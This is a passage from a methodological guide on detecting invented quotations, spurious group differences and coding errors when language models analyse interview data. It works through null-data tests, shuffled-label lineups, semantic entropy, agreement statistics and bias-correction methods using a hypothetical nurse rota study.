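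A program can also introduce a bias that nobody chose. An earlier version of the Geneva system favoured the longest submissions, and therefore the wordiest participants. The team replaced this preference with selection criteria and a minimum length of 40 words. That minimum may suit written coursework, but in the rota study it would exclude "It's the switching back that finishes me", which has seven words.

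The hardest omissions to notice are passages the model never quoted. For any course with more than 1,000 learners, the same earlier system based every qualitative claim on a sample of 40 people. Its reports could present the results as describing everyone, even if every quotation was verbatim.

A coverage count is a partial remedy. The program already knows where each genuine quotation comes from, so it can count them by participant and by position in the interview. In the rota study, the three invented quotations have no position, which leaves 297. After the researcher corrects the speakers, the count might look like this:

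| Nurses | First third of interview | Middle third | Last third | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days (12) | 72 | 40 | 21 | 133 |
| Nights (12) | 83 | 50 | 31 | 164 |
| All | 155 | 90 | 52 | 297 |

Just over half of the quotations come from the first third of the interviews and fewer than a fifth from the last. The model may have neglected later pages, as Copilot did, or the interviewer may have asked about the rota first and ended with small talk. To find out, the researcher can read the last third of several interviews and note anything relevant that the model left out.

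The same count by nurse would show whether a few people supply most of the evidence. It should account for how much each nurse said, since a nurse who spoke for two hours will naturally be quoted more often than one who spoke for 30 minutes. A count for each theme is also useful. In one of the datasets that Jowsey and colleagues examined, the human researchers supported each theme with quotations from two to eight documents, while Copilot took each theme's quotations from a single document.

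Researchers should also count the inputs and check that the output accounts for each one. In a test of its current version, the Geneva system compared its output with a list of all 90 learners and found exactly one record for each. This rules out missing participants, but a record may still omit the most important thing a participant wrote.

Coverage counts stop being informative if they become a target. A researcher who asks the model for one quotation from every nurse will get an evenly filled table, including quotations from nurses who had little to say on the subject. The count is most useful when the researcher makes it after the analysis to decide which transcripts to reread.

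## Testing whether a reported pattern comes from the data

In May 2026 the mathematician Adam Kucharski tested Microsoft's Copilot on a comparison whose answer he already knew (*Real signals or artificial stereotypes?*). He created 2,000 free-text survey responses about emotions and labelled them "UK". He then copied them, labelled the copies "US", shuffled all 4,000 together and asked Copilot how the two countries differed. The two sets of responses were identical, but Copilot described differences in "tone, intensity, and wording style".

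For a second dataset, Kucharski had a language model write 200 statements about career aspirations, then copied the same 200 statements under the name of each of five countries. Copilot ran a keyword count, which came out the same for every country. It then offered a more detailed breakdown with invented differences, in which Italians were three times as likely as Britons to want a career in the arts and Americans were 1.5 times as focused on business as the French.

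Both analyses could easily have passed a quotation check, because every statement in the file appeared under every country. Detecting an invented pattern requires a different kind of test.

### Repeats with other labels and other models

To test whether stereotypes about the countries explained the reported differences, Frailey (2026), in *Don't Trust LLMs with Open-Ended Text Analysis*, renamed them "country one", "country two" and so on. Frailey expected Copilot to find no differences without the real names, but it still reported some. In the career data, it also gave each numbered country a real flag, starting with Canada's and Brazil's. Apparently, asking Copilot to compare groups was enough for it to report differences between them.

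The Decoder's *Why you shouldn't leave model selection on default in Copilot* describes a repeat of the career test with other models.

| Tester | Data and labels | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kucharski | Emotions and careers, real country names | Copilot, auto mode | Invented differences |
| Frailey | Emotions and careers, neutral labels | Copilot, "smart" mode | Invented differences |
| Frailey | Emotions, neutral labels | Copilot, "think deeper" mode | Invented differences |
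| Frailey | Emotions and careers, neutral labels | Claude Opus 4.6 | Found the duplicates by running scripts |
| The Decoder | Careers, real country names | Copilot in auto mode, Gemini Flash 3.5 | Stereotypes, with quotations that seemed to come from the file |
| The Decoder | Careers, real country names | Copilot and Gemini, switched to thinking models | Found the duplicates |
| The Decoder | Careers, real country names | ChatGPT Instant, Claude Opus 4.7 | Found the duplicates by running Python code |

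Copilot's slower mode failed in one repeat and succeeded in the other. The testers used different datasets and perhaps different versions of the service, and neither ran the test often enough to estimate a failure rate. The failures matter mainly because they occurred in default modes, which many people never change. Kucharski also mentions a follow-up in which Claude reportedly identified the data as fake but miscounted the statements in one run and hallucinated in another, after a prompt that told it to act as a statistics expert.

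The models that passed searched for identical text. That works on copies, but real answers are only similar. A script that compares text would not match "I want to open a bakery" with "My dream is a little bread shop", so a model has to judge whether they express the same ambition, and its prior can influence that judgement. Kucharski points out that a model given the statements one at a time may apply its categories inconsistently, because it processes each statement without the rest of the dataset.

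Frailey's last test used more realistic data. Claude wrote 1,000 different responses, and Frailey assigned country numbers to them at random. Claude then produced charts and a summary of "real but moderate" differences between countries in the opening verbs, the certainty of the language, the framing of sentences and the themes.

Unlike Copilot's percentages, Claude's counts may have been correct. Random groups always differ a little. If 20% of all the responses began with "I hope", the shares in five random groups of 200 would typically be off by about three percentage points, and the highest and lowest would differ by six or seven points on average. Claude's mistake was to call such differences real. A researcher therefore has to guard against both differences that aren't in the data and differences that are there only by chance.

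Language models also report nonexistent patterns in data other than text about people. In *The Idola Tribus of AI* (2025), models had to identify the rule behind series of numbers. They sometimes asserted a pattern in random series instead of saying there was none, and models that reason before answering did this too.

### Four null-data tests

In a null-data test, the researcher runs an analysis on material they know contains no pattern. Kucharski's experiment is one version, and three related checks address some of its limitations.

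| Test | What the researcher does | Warning sign | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicated data | Puts copies of the same transcripts in both groups | Any reported difference | A model may recognise exact copies and still fail on real data |
| Neutral labels | Calls the groups A and B | The reported difference disappears or changes | The text itself may reveal the group |
| Shuffled labels | Assigns people to the groups at random | Differences as strong as those in the real report | Needs many reports, and the text must not reveal the group |
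| No data | Asks the question without the transcripts | An answer that matches the reported finding | The prior may happen to be right |

These tests are informative only if they use the same prompt, model and settings as the real analysis. The researcher should also write down beforehand what would count as a failure. Kucharski gives similar advice to people who suspect that another model would have done better, because any outcome can seem obvious afterwards.

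Neutral labels don't remove cues to group identity from the text itself. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models in two experiments with more than four million judgements. In one experiment, which covered 39 labelling tasks, 18 of the models rated texts with names associated with Black people as more aggressive, and 17 rated people with Asian names as more intelligent. In the rota study, calling the night nurses "Group B" does little to hide who they are if the transcripts are full of remarks about sleeping in daylight.

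A researcher can test such cues by changing them. For example, the researcher could take 50 passages in which the shift makes no difference to the meaning, swap "nights" and "days", and have the model code both versions. If the model applies "isolated" more often to the night versions, it is coding the shift as well as what the nurse said.

One reader of Kucharski's post wondered whether a model would give the same answers to the same questions with no data attached. Checking this takes a minute. For the rota study, the prompt could be "How would you expect day and night nurses to differ in their views of a new rota?" If the model replies that night nurses will worry more about patient safety, and the analysis reports the same thing, the finding may still be true, because stereotypes about shift work can be accurate. But before believing it, the researcher should count the nurses who raised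 patient safety, which in this study was five in each group.

### Shuffled labels in the rota study

Suppose the model reports that day and night nurses experience the rota very differently. The researcher can find out whether this report is any stronger than those the model writes about meaningless groups:

1. Remove names and anything that reveals the shift. For example, "on nights" becomes "on my shift".
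2. Divide the 24 nurses at random into two groups of 12, called A and B, and do this 19 times. Add the true division as a twentieth. Everything a nurse said stays together.
3. Send the same request for each of the 20 divisions, with no memory of the others.
4. Have a colleague put the 20 reports in random order. A reader who hasn't seen the transcripts or the earlier findings then ranks them by how strong a difference they describe.
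5. Look up which report had the true labels.

If the shift has nothing to do with what the nurses said, the true division is another random division, and its report will come first 1 time in 20. First place is therefore evidence of a difference at the usual 5% level. Third place or better is weak evidence, because it would happen by chance 3 times in 20. With 99 shuffled reports instead of 19, the true one would come first by chance 1 time in 100.

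Statisticians use the same design for graphs. *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (Li, Cook and colleagues, 2023) describes the "lineup", which Buja and colleagues proposed in 2009. The researcher hides the real graph among others, often 19, plotted from data without the pattern, and an observer picks the one that looks most different. The method exists because people tend to read too much into a single graph. Li and colleagues mention a published study in which researchers saw a separation between groups of genes that did not differ in their activity. Readers can easily make the same mistake with a single well-written report about two groups of nurses.

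The first step, removing cues to the labels from the transcripts, is the hardest. If the transcripts still mention nights, only the true report will have labels that fit the text, and it may stand out for that reason alone. When there are too many cues to remove, the researcher can code the transcripts one at a time and then shuffle the labels on the finished table of codes.

At that point the comparison no longer needs a model. Li and colleagues advise against a lineup when an ordinary statistical test will do, because using human judges takes more effort. Suppose nine of 12 night nurses and three of 12 day nurses have the code "isolated". Of the 2,704,156 ways to divide the 24 nurses into labelled groups of 12, 3.9% give a gap at least that wide in either direction. For seven nurses against five, the figure is 68%, so a report that emphasized that gap would be describing noise.

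Shuffling a finished table tests only whether a pattern could be due to chance. If the model applied "isolated" too readily whenever a nurse mentioned nights, the codes are already biased, and the true division will stand out from the shuffled ones because of that bias. The test with swapped shift words can detect this.

When the true report comes first in a valid test, that supports only the claim that the groups differ. The report may still contain false details, and the difference may come from something else, such as most of the night nurses working on one ward. Repeating the test for many comparisons also makes a false success more likely. With ten independent comparisons and no real differences, the chance that at least one true report comes first is 40%.

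A failed test is also ambiguous, because with 12 nurses in each group only a large difference will stand out. But if the reader finds as many contrasts in each of the 20 reports, the model is writing contrasts regardless of the labels, and the original report is not evidence of a difference between the groups.

### Repeated runs and rephrased prompts

An easier check is to run the same request several times. Details the model makes up often change between runs, while those it takes from the text are more likely to recur.

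Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, measured how much the results of open-ended text analysis vary. They gave eight leading models 100 customer-support records and asked for the top reasons for feedback, the top problems and the top feature requests, with ten runs per question. For each pair of runs they calculated theme churn:

theme churn = 1 − 2 × matched themes / total themes in both runs

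If two runs each list five themes and have two in common, the churn is 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. Claude Fable 5 had the lowest average churn, 0.62, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest, 0.88. So even the most consistent model changed more than half of its themes, on average, between runs with the same records and question.

The figures depend on how similar two theme names must be to count as a match. In a second set of runs, Claude Fable 5's churn was 0.55, but it fell to 0.36 with looser matching and rose to 0.81 with stricter matching. The questions probably inflated the churn. Asking for the top three problems makes the model drop the fourth, so two runs with nearly the same ranking can produce different lists.

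A fixed set of categories reduced churn far more than changing the wording of the prompt. On 1,000 records, Claude Opus 4.8 had a churn of 0.77 when it grouped the records afresh each time. An agent that ran on the same model but used stored themes and labels already attached to each record scored 0.10. Splitting the records into ten batches without stored themes did not help (0.84). None of three prompt wordings came close to the agent's result, including one with instructions to use consistent labels and clear boundaries. For interview research, this favours agreeing on a codebook and counting from coded passages over repeatedly asking for "the main themes". Bagal and colleagues caution that rebuilding the stored themes could bring the instability back, and that a system can repeat the same wrong answer.

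Coding with fixed labels is steadier but still varies. *Prompt Engineering Strategies for LLM-based Qualitative Coding of Psychological Safety* (2026) repeated each set-up ten times. Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement score ranged from 0.36 to 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so a paper reporting only one run could have given either figure.

Questions with a single right answer cause fewer problems. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* found only a handful of clear inconsistencies when fact-checkers put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Small lapses still add up. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on easy questions in November 2026. The five best were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to get every repeat and every close variant of a question right.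 Most of the errors involved images, so the models should do better on text alone.

*Multi-LLM Thematic Analysis with Dual Reliability Metrics* (2025) runs the analysis six times, matches similar themes across runs and keeps those that appear in at least half. It reports the percentage of runs in which each theme appears, so a theme found in five of six runs gets 83%. These percentages are a reasonable way to decide which themes to read first, but the cutoff is a poor way to decide which to discard. A theme that appears in only one run may be invented, or it may reflect something in the data that the other runs missed, such as two nurses in a set of staff interviews who had asked for a new rota.

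Frequent themes can also be false. Frailey ran two Copilot analyses of the emotion data in different modes, and in both, Copilot attributed "vivid, metaphorical" language to Country 1. The countries had identical responses, so the agreement between the analyses was evidence only of how Copilot tends to respond.

Rephrasing the question can expose some of those habits. Kucharski's prompt, "How do US and UK differ in their responses?", presupposes a difference. It is better to ask whether the groups differ and to state that "no clear difference" is an acceptable answer. The researcher can also open a new chat and ask the model to explain the opposite claim. If it explains why day nurses worry more about safety as readily as it explained why night nurses do, neither explanation is evidence of a real difference. Another easy variation is to change the order in which the groups appear.

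### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed a way to put a number on disagreement between runs. They wanted to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are wrong and also arbitrary, so that the model gives a different one if it tries again. Their method samples several answers, usually ten, and groups them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. The semantic entropy is then

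H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i.

Suppose the researcher asks ten times what troubled Nurse 15 most about the rota. Six answers say the changeovers between shifts, three say the short notice and one says isolation. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1:

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. Ten answers with the same meaning would score 0, and ten with different meanings would score ln 10, or 2.30. A score of 0.90 gives the researcher a reason to read Nurse 15's transcript before that of a nurse who scored 0, though it doesn't identify the right answer. This version needs only the answers, so it works with commercial models.

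Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on questions with known answers. They measured the probability that a wrong answer scores higher than a right one, which is 0.5 if the score is no better than chance and 1 if it is perfect. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, this probability averaged 0.79 for semantic entropy and 0.69 for a version that ignored meaning. The models included Llama 2 and others of its generation.

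Later results are mixed. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reached the same performance with 41% fewer samples on average. In *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy alone scored only 0.60 on a new benchmark, while a combination of 31 signals reached 0.82. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) studied long answers from small open models. Fabrications that followed an earlier one had 28% to 34% lower entropy than the first, although the later ones were nearly four times as common. Once a model has written something false, it may continue from there with little uncertainty.

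Interpretive analysis raises two further difficulties. First, a high score can reflect real ambiguity. Ten readings of Nurse 18's "It's fine, you get used to anything" might divide evenly between acceptance and resignation, as ten people's readings might. Second, grouping by meaning suits claims better than quotations. A model that invents "I feel like a ghost in this hospital" in one run may invent "Nobody here knows I exist" in the next. The two could be grouped together and make the evidence look stable, even though the change in wording is the sign of invention.

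### Errors that every run repeats

Farquhar and colleagues state that their method, semantic entropy, "does not help when LLM outputs are systematically bad". Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this limitation in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They drew 15 further samples for each wrong answer and separated the errors that changed from those that kept the same meaning every time. Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on the errors that changed, but only between 0.36 and 0.54 on the repeated errors, which is no better than guessing and often worse.

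Repeated errors get a low score almost by definition, since ten identical answers have no entropy whether they are right or wrong. As models grew from about 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, the number of unstable errors fell sharply, but the number of repeated errors stayed level or rose slightly. Running a prompt repeatedly may therefore catch a smaller share of the errors that better models still make. In a separate experiment, *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that a small Llama model gave the same answer in all ten runs for about 12% of its hallucinations.

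Repeated runs can agree on a conclusion the data don't support because each run starts from the same prior. Random choices between tokens produce variety only where the model gives several continuations a similar probability. If training has made "night nurses worry more about safety" by far the most likely conclusion, ten runs will probably all reach it, and a score of 0 will make the claim look well founded. Shuffling the labels can expose this error because it changes the data but not the prior.

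### A second model as checker

Some evidence supports checking with a different model, which might not have the same prior. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B repeated the same error every time it answered a question, Llama3.1-70B repeated that error too on only 9.6% of those questions. Models have also done fairly well at checking narrow questions, such as whether a quotation supports a claim, which Zhang and colleagues tested.

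But models from different companies share more errors than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. More accurate models had more errors in common, even across companies. This is consistent with the 9.6%, which also includes the questions that the second model got right.

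A checker that makes the same errors as the model it checks overestimates that model's accuracy, because it approves wrong answers it would also have given. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models used as judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked three newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, to choose the better of two responses, and compared each choice with a reference label. On 400 pairs from one dataset, the models' accuracy averaged 92% and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. If two checkers are each wrong 8% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.64% of cases. With a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong in about 4.8% of cases, so when the first makes a mistake, the second makes it too about 60% of the time.

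Hossain and colleagues convert the correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

For the three models, the effective number is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or 1.4. The main group of ten smaller judges, with an average correlation of 0.21, had an effective number of about 3.5. A majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, hardly better than their average accuracy. On a second dataset, about the safety of responses, their average accuracy was 71% and the majority vote scored 68%. Adding eight other judges, five of them small open models, raised the effective number on the first dataset to 3.8, but the vote became slightly less accurate (91.5%). These tasks differ from judging whether a code fits an interview passage, so the correlations may differ too.

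Switching to another type of checker may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with "decision models", another kind of automated judge. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when they were instructed to avoid its known weaknesses and run at high reasoning effort. Some of these errors may reflect disagreement among the human raters.

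In the rota study, a second model from another company could review the 2,000 coded segments. Its input should include the passage, the interviewer's question and the code's definition, but not the nurse's shift or the first model's reason, which might bias the review. If it flags 150 codes, a person can start with those. Its agreement with the other 1,850 is much weaker evidence, particularly for codes that fit a stereotype, so the person also needs to read a random sample of the 1,850.

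## Measuring the model's coding against human coding, and correcting for its errors

Having people independently code a random sample of segments can reveal errors that two models share. It also shows how often the model is wrong and in which direction, which is enough to correct some of a study's results. The method suits codes with a written definition, but it will be of little use to reflexive researchers, who reject agreement as a standard.

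### Drawing and coding the sample

Suppose the researcher in the rota study wants to know how well the model applied the code "isolated" across the 2,000 segments. Software picks 200 of them at random, and the researcher records the seed, a starting number that lets someone else repeat the draw. Taking the first 200 segments, or the most interesting ones, would test the model on only some of the nurses. This example treats the 2,000 segments as the whole dataset, but a real sample should also include turns the model left uncoded, since it may have missed the code there.

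Kravets-Meinke, Schmid-Petri and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Large Language Models (gLLMs) in Content Analysis*, report recommendations for the size of the human-coded sample that range from 100 to 1,250 texts. The rarity of the code matters more than the size of the dataset. Törnberg sets a practical minimum of 20 to 30 examples of each category. If 9% of the segments express isolation, a sample of 200 will contain about 18 examples, and getting 30 would take about 330 segments. Kravets-Meinke and colleagues also mention a looser rule that allows 100 texts with only two examples of the rarer category, which are too few to tell whether a model finds half of the cases in that category or nearly all of them.

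The coders should see each segment, the interviewer's question, the surrounding turns and the codebook, but not the model's codes. Someone who sees "isolated" next to a passage will tend to look for reasons to accept that code. The reference coding in Hill and colleagues' study may show how large this effect can be. One researcher coded the focus-group transcript, and a second reviewed that coding and marked disagreements. They agreed on 99% of decisions, with a kappa of 0.93 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but this doesn't measure independent agreement because the second researcher had seen the first's codes. Two analysts who worked blind averaged only 0.34 against the panel's final version, though part of the gap probably arose because the panel had written the codes together.

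Kravets-Meinke and colleagues recommend having three coders work separately and letting the majority decide each case. They advise against settling disagreements by discussion, because senior colleagues tend to prevail. They also advise against keeping only the cases on which everyone agreed, because this removes the difficult ones and makes the model look more accurate than it is. A majority can still be wrong. In one study they cite, GPT-3.5 recognised that a search query about a local politician's relationship status was political, which every human coder had missed. Rereading only the disagreements and correcting the human coding favours the model, because segments that both the model and the humans got wrong are not reread. Rereading some of the agreements too makes the check fairer.

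### Tuning the prompt on other segments

A test score will be too high if the researcher used the same segments to improve the prompt. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) works through an example in which a model rates students' study goals for specificity, from 0 to 2. The model's rating was one point higher than the expert's in seven of ten conversations and matched it in the other three. In explaining one rating, the model called the goal "specific, measurable, and actionable", so it was judging more than specificity. Rewriting the prompt eventually raised the agreement score from 0.22 to 0.89. The diagnosis was useful, but a score from conversations that guided the rewriting doesn't measure how well the prompt will do on others.

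Choosing the best of several prompts has the same effect. If ten prompts each truly agree with a person on 90% of segments, and their errors are unrelated, the best of them will typically score about 94% on a test of 100 segments. The researcher then picks a prompt that scored well partly by luck and reports that score as its accuracy, which Fang and colleagues call the winner's curse.

Their solution is to divide the human-coded data, using 10% to 20% to develop prompts, 40% to 60% to choose between them and 20% to 30% for the final test. In the rota study, that would leave 40 to 60 of the 200 segments for the final test, including about five examples of isolation. A team that compares only two or three prompts would do better to develop them on a separate set of perhaps 50 segments and save all 200 random ones for the final test. The development set doesn't have to be random and is more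 useful if it includes hard cases. Anyone who changes the prompt after seeing the final result needs a new sample.

### One table, five measures

Suppose the rota sample gives these counts for "isolated":

| | Person marks the code | Person does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model marks the code | 14 | 10 | 24 |
| Model does not | 4 | 172 | 176 |
| Total | 18 | 182 | 200 |

Percentage agreement is the share of segments on which the two coders made the same decision, here (14 + 172)/200, or 93%. As Zupic notes, methodologists have long criticised it because it doesn't account for chance agreement. Two coders who rarely use a code will agree on most segments even without reading the text.

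Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The model marks 12% of the segments and the person marks 9%. If each marked segments at random at those rates, they would both mark 1.1% of the segments (0.12 × 0.09) and both leave 80.1% unmarked (0.88 × 0.91). Chance agreement is therefore 81.2%. Observed agreement is 93.0%, so kappa is (0.930 − 0.812)/(1 − 0.812), or 0.63.

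Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula but estimates chance agreement as 2q(1 − q), where q is the average of the two coders' shares. Here q is 10.5%, so chance agreement is only 18.8%, and AC1 is (0.930 − 0.188)/(1 − 0.188), or 0.91.

Sensitivity and specificity treat the person's coding as correct. Sensitivity is the share of the segments coded by the person that the model also coded, 14/18 or 78%. Specificity is the share of the other segments that the model also left uncoded, 172/182 or 95%.

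Comparing the model with an imaginary coder who marks nothing shows how much these measures differ:

| Measure | Model | Coder who marks nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 93% | 91% |
| Kappa | 0.63 | 0 |
| AC1 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Sensitivity | 78% | 0% |
| Specificity | 95% | 100% |

Dunivin (2025), in *Scaling hermeneutics*, objects that AC1 in effect rewards agreement that a code is absent, and considers an earlier study's results hard to interpret because the study relied on AC1. The table supports the objection. But kappa falls as a code becomes rarer, even if the model's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. In that case, if only 2% of the segments expressed isolation, kappa would drop from 0.63 to 0.33.

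The best solution is to publish the four counts, from which readers can calculate any measure they want. Readers can also see that the person rejected 10 of the 24 segments the model marked, which matters if the paper will quote from those segments. They can also see how little data some measures are based on. The sensitivity of 78% is based on 18 segments, so its 95% interval runs from about 55% to 91%.

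### What "non-inferior to humans" means

Hill and colleagues found that the models rarely invented evidence. They also compared how the models and human analysts applied a fixed set of codes. Each coder decided whether each of ten codes applied to each segment of the focus-group transcript, 1,240 decisions in all. The panel's codes served as the reference, and the panel applied each code to an average of 7.8% of segments. The last column below is derived from that 7.8% and does not appear in the study.

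| Compared with the panel | Two blinded analysts (mean) | Three model tools (mean) | Coder who marks nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 92.7% | 93.5% | 92.2% |
| Kappa | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0 |
| AC1 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Sensitivity | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Specificity | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1 |

Hill and colleagues conclude that the models were "non-inferior" to human analysts at this task, meaning that the data make it unlikely that the models fell short by more than a set margin, here 0.03 on AC1. A coder who marked nothing would have matched the human average on AC1, so this test barely distinguishes careful coding from no coding. ChatGPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet were even rated superior to the humans, although ChatGPT-5 found only 27% of the panel's codes and the humans found 34%.

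Kappa is low mainly because the models and the blinded analysts all missed most of what the panel had marked. Hill and colleagues attribute it to the rarity of the codes, but that can't be the main reason, because "isolated" is almost as rare in the rota example and kappa there is 0.63. "Non-inferior to humans" here means about as good as two people who each found between 28% and 41% of the panel's codes. The codebook may be partly at fault. If two qualified analysts can't find most of the codes from their definitions, the definitions may leave out something the panel took for granted, and a model has no better way of guessing it.

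Agreement also varied widely between codes, which the averages don't show. For remarks about human-AI interaction in healthcare, the models' mean kappa was 0.50 and the analysts' was 0.11. For remarks about involving patients in design, the models scored 0.02, about chance level, and the analysts scored 0.15.

Other interpretive codes have produced much better scores. Dunivin had GPT-4 code newspaper passages about the scholar and activist W.E.B. Du Bois. One code, for example, marked passages that mention him alongside others to represent a culture or an era. Kappa was above 0.6 for eight of the nine codes. Average kappa was 0.68 when each request covered one code and 0.60 when the prompt contained the whole codebook. Asking the model to give a reason raised average kappa by a similar amount. Dunivin had rewritten the code definitions for the model and tested them repeatedly, which may explain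 part of the difference from Hill and colleagues' results.

### How coding errors change a finding

Researchers usually count codes to make claims about people, such as that night nurses feel more isolated than day nurses. How coding errors affect such a claim depends on how the errors are distributed.

If the model makes errors at the same rates in both groups, a real difference between them will look smaller. Suppose 20% of night segments and 10% of day segments truly express isolation. With the sensitivity and specificity from the sample, the model would mark about 20% and 13%, so the ten-point gap would shrink to about seven. Fang and colleagues show a similar effect in a simulated regression, where random errors in the ratings of students' goals cut the estimated slope from 0.49 to 0.29.

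Errors that differ between groups are more dangerous because they can create a difference. Here are the same 200 segments divided by shift:

| | Day nurses | Night nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Both mark the code | 7 | 7 |
| Model only | 2 | 8 |
| Person only | 2 | 2 |
| Neither | 89 | 83 |
| Model's share | 9% | 15% |
| Person's share | 9% | 9% |

The person finds no difference, but the model marks a share of the night segments that is six percentage points higher, perhaps because it associates night work with loneliness. If the same gap held across all 2,000 segments, a simple test treating them as independent would give a p-value below 0.001, and interviewing more nurses would only make the false finding look more certain.

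### Correcting the estimate

The human-coded sample can remove this kind of error from a total. The model marks 12% of all 2,000 segments, and in the sample it marks three points more than the person does:

corrected share = 12% − (12% − 9%) = 9%

The corrected share equals the person's share only because the model marked 12% of both the sample and the full dataset. If it had marked 13% of the full dataset, the corrected share would be 10%.

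The correction is only as precise as the measurement of the model's error. The two coders disagreed on 7% of the sample, so the standard error of the corrected share is

√((0.07 − 0.03²) / 200) = 1.9 percentage points

The person's 200 codes alone give a standard error of √(0.09 × 0.91 / 200), or 2.0 percentage points. Adding the model's codes for 2,000 segments improves the estimate about as much as coding another 37 segments by hand.

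A mediocre model therefore saves very little human coding once the researcher corrects for its errors, though a good one can save a lot. If the model and the person had disagreed on only three of the 200 segments, two that the model marked and one that it missed, the standard error would be 0.9 points. A person working alone would need to code about 1,100 segments to match that. If they had disagreed on much more than 8% of segments, this correction would have been less precise than ignoring the model's codes.

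Some methods avoid that last problem by giving the model's codes only partial weight. In this example, a weight of about 0.56 would reduce the standard error to 1.6 points, equivalent to hand-coding about 135 more segments. That is a larger gain than 37, but still modest.

The same subtraction corrects the comparison between shifts, giving a difference of zero with a standard error of about 3.7 points. This removes the false finding, but a real difference of up to about seven points in either direction is still possible. Only more human coding or a better model would narrow that range.

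Statisticians have extended this idea to regressions and other analyses. Design-based supervised learning, which Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, describe and test, gives every segment a corrected label. In its simplest form, the rule for the segments that a person has coded is

corrected label = model's label + (person's label − model's label) / probability of selection

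All other segments keep the model's label. In the rota study, each segment had a 10% chance of being selected. A segment that only the model marked gets 1 + (0 − 1)/0.1, or −9, and one that only the person marked gets 0 + (1 − 0)/0.1, or 10. These values are far from 0 and 1 because each sampled error stands in for ten in the full dataset. The corrected labels add up to 240 − 100 + 40, or 180, which is 9% of the 2,000 segments. The researcher can use them in a regression in place of the model's labels. The full method also uses the human codes to improve the model's labels before correcting them.

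The rule works with unequal chances of selection as long as the researcher knows them and none is zero. A team can therefore get more examples of a rare code by sampling more of the segments that the model marked, without biasing the result. The method can't use a sample that someone picked by eye, because its selection probabilities are unknown.

Prediction-powered inference similarly measures the model's error on the human-coded data and adjusts the estimate for it. Fang and colleagues list free software for both methods. The R package dsl can correct errors in either the outcome or a predictor, while the Python package ppi_py corrects only the outcome. If the rota study uses isolation to predict which nurses plan to resign, isolation is a predictor, so of the two packages only dsl could correct errors in how the model coded it.

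### How the choice of model and prompt can decide a result

Baumann and colleagues measured how often a model's labels and human labels lead to different statistical conclusions. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science datasets, such as deciding whether a sentence in a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. Eighteen models labelled the texts with several prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups, once with the human labels and once with each set of model labels.

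Even the best models led to the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time. The smallest did so about 50% of the time, close to the 53% expected from random labels. These figures give equal weight to cases with and without a real difference. GPT-4o's labels showed a significant difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels showed one, GPT-4o's labels missed it in 32% of cases and reversed its direction in 4%.

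High coding accuracy did not guarantee correct conclusions. In one task, some combinations of model and prompt scored 93% on a standard accuracy measure (the weighted F1 score) but still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Results with p-values near the usual significance threshold of 0.05 were the least reliable.

A dishonest researcher can also easily produce a false finding by choosing the right model and prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 70%. An honest researcher who keeps adjusting the prompt can produce a false finding by accident. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the model and prompt in advance and reporting every combination tried.

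The percentages probably don't carry over directly to interview research with current models. The newest models in the study belong to the GPT-4o generation. A conclusion counts as wrong whenever the results from the two sets of labels fall on different sides of the threshold, even if the estimates are close. About half of the hypotheses came from splitting texts by keyword rather than from questions the original data were collected to answer. But the team removed texts on which the human coders disagreed. Interviews are full of such passages, so the study may understate the problem for interview research.

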